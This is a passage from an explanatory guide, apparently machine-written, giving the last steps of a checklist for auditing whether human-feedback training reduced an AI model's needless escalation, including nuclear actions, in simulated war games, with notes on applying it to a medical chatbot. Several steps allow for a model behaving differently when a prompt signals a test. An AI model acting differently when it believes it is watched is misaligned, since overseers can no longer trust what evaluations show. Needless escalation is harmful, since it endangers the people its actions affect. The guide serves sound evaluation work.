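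3. **Change one kind of pressure at a time.** The same scenario appears with and without a deadline, a losing position and an explicit objective. If a change alters the right answer, the experts write a new list of acceptable actions. Swapping the countries' names should not alter the answer unless their policies differ.
4. **Use long games as well as single questions.** Some games should let the model describe its own moves.
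5. **Repeat each test enough times.** If a model takes an action in 1% of runs, the auditor needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
6. **Vary the signs of a test.** Some prompts mention an evaluation, while others resemble real work as closely as possible.
7. **Count both kinds of error.** The auditor reports needless escalations and failures to act separately, with nuclear actions in a category of their own.
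8. **Repeat the audit after every update.** Results for one version may not apply to the next.

The auditor can credit the comparisons with reducing over-escalation if the version trained on them needlessly escalates less often than the version just before it and fails to act no more often. The reduction must hold under every kind of pressure and whether or not the prompt mentions a test. If it disappears under a deadline, the developer needs feedback on scenarios with deadlines from reviewers who have passed a test on such cases. If it disappears when the prompt doesn't mention a test, the developer should not expect it in real use.

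The same steps work for the medical chatbot, with frightened patients in place of deadlines and the cost rule in place of the experts' lists. A simulated war has no later outcomes to check the experts' lists against, so a second group of experts, from other countries and professions, should write its own lists. If the model improves when judged by one group's lists but gets worse when judged by the other's, the audit has not shown that the feedback corrected the model's bias.
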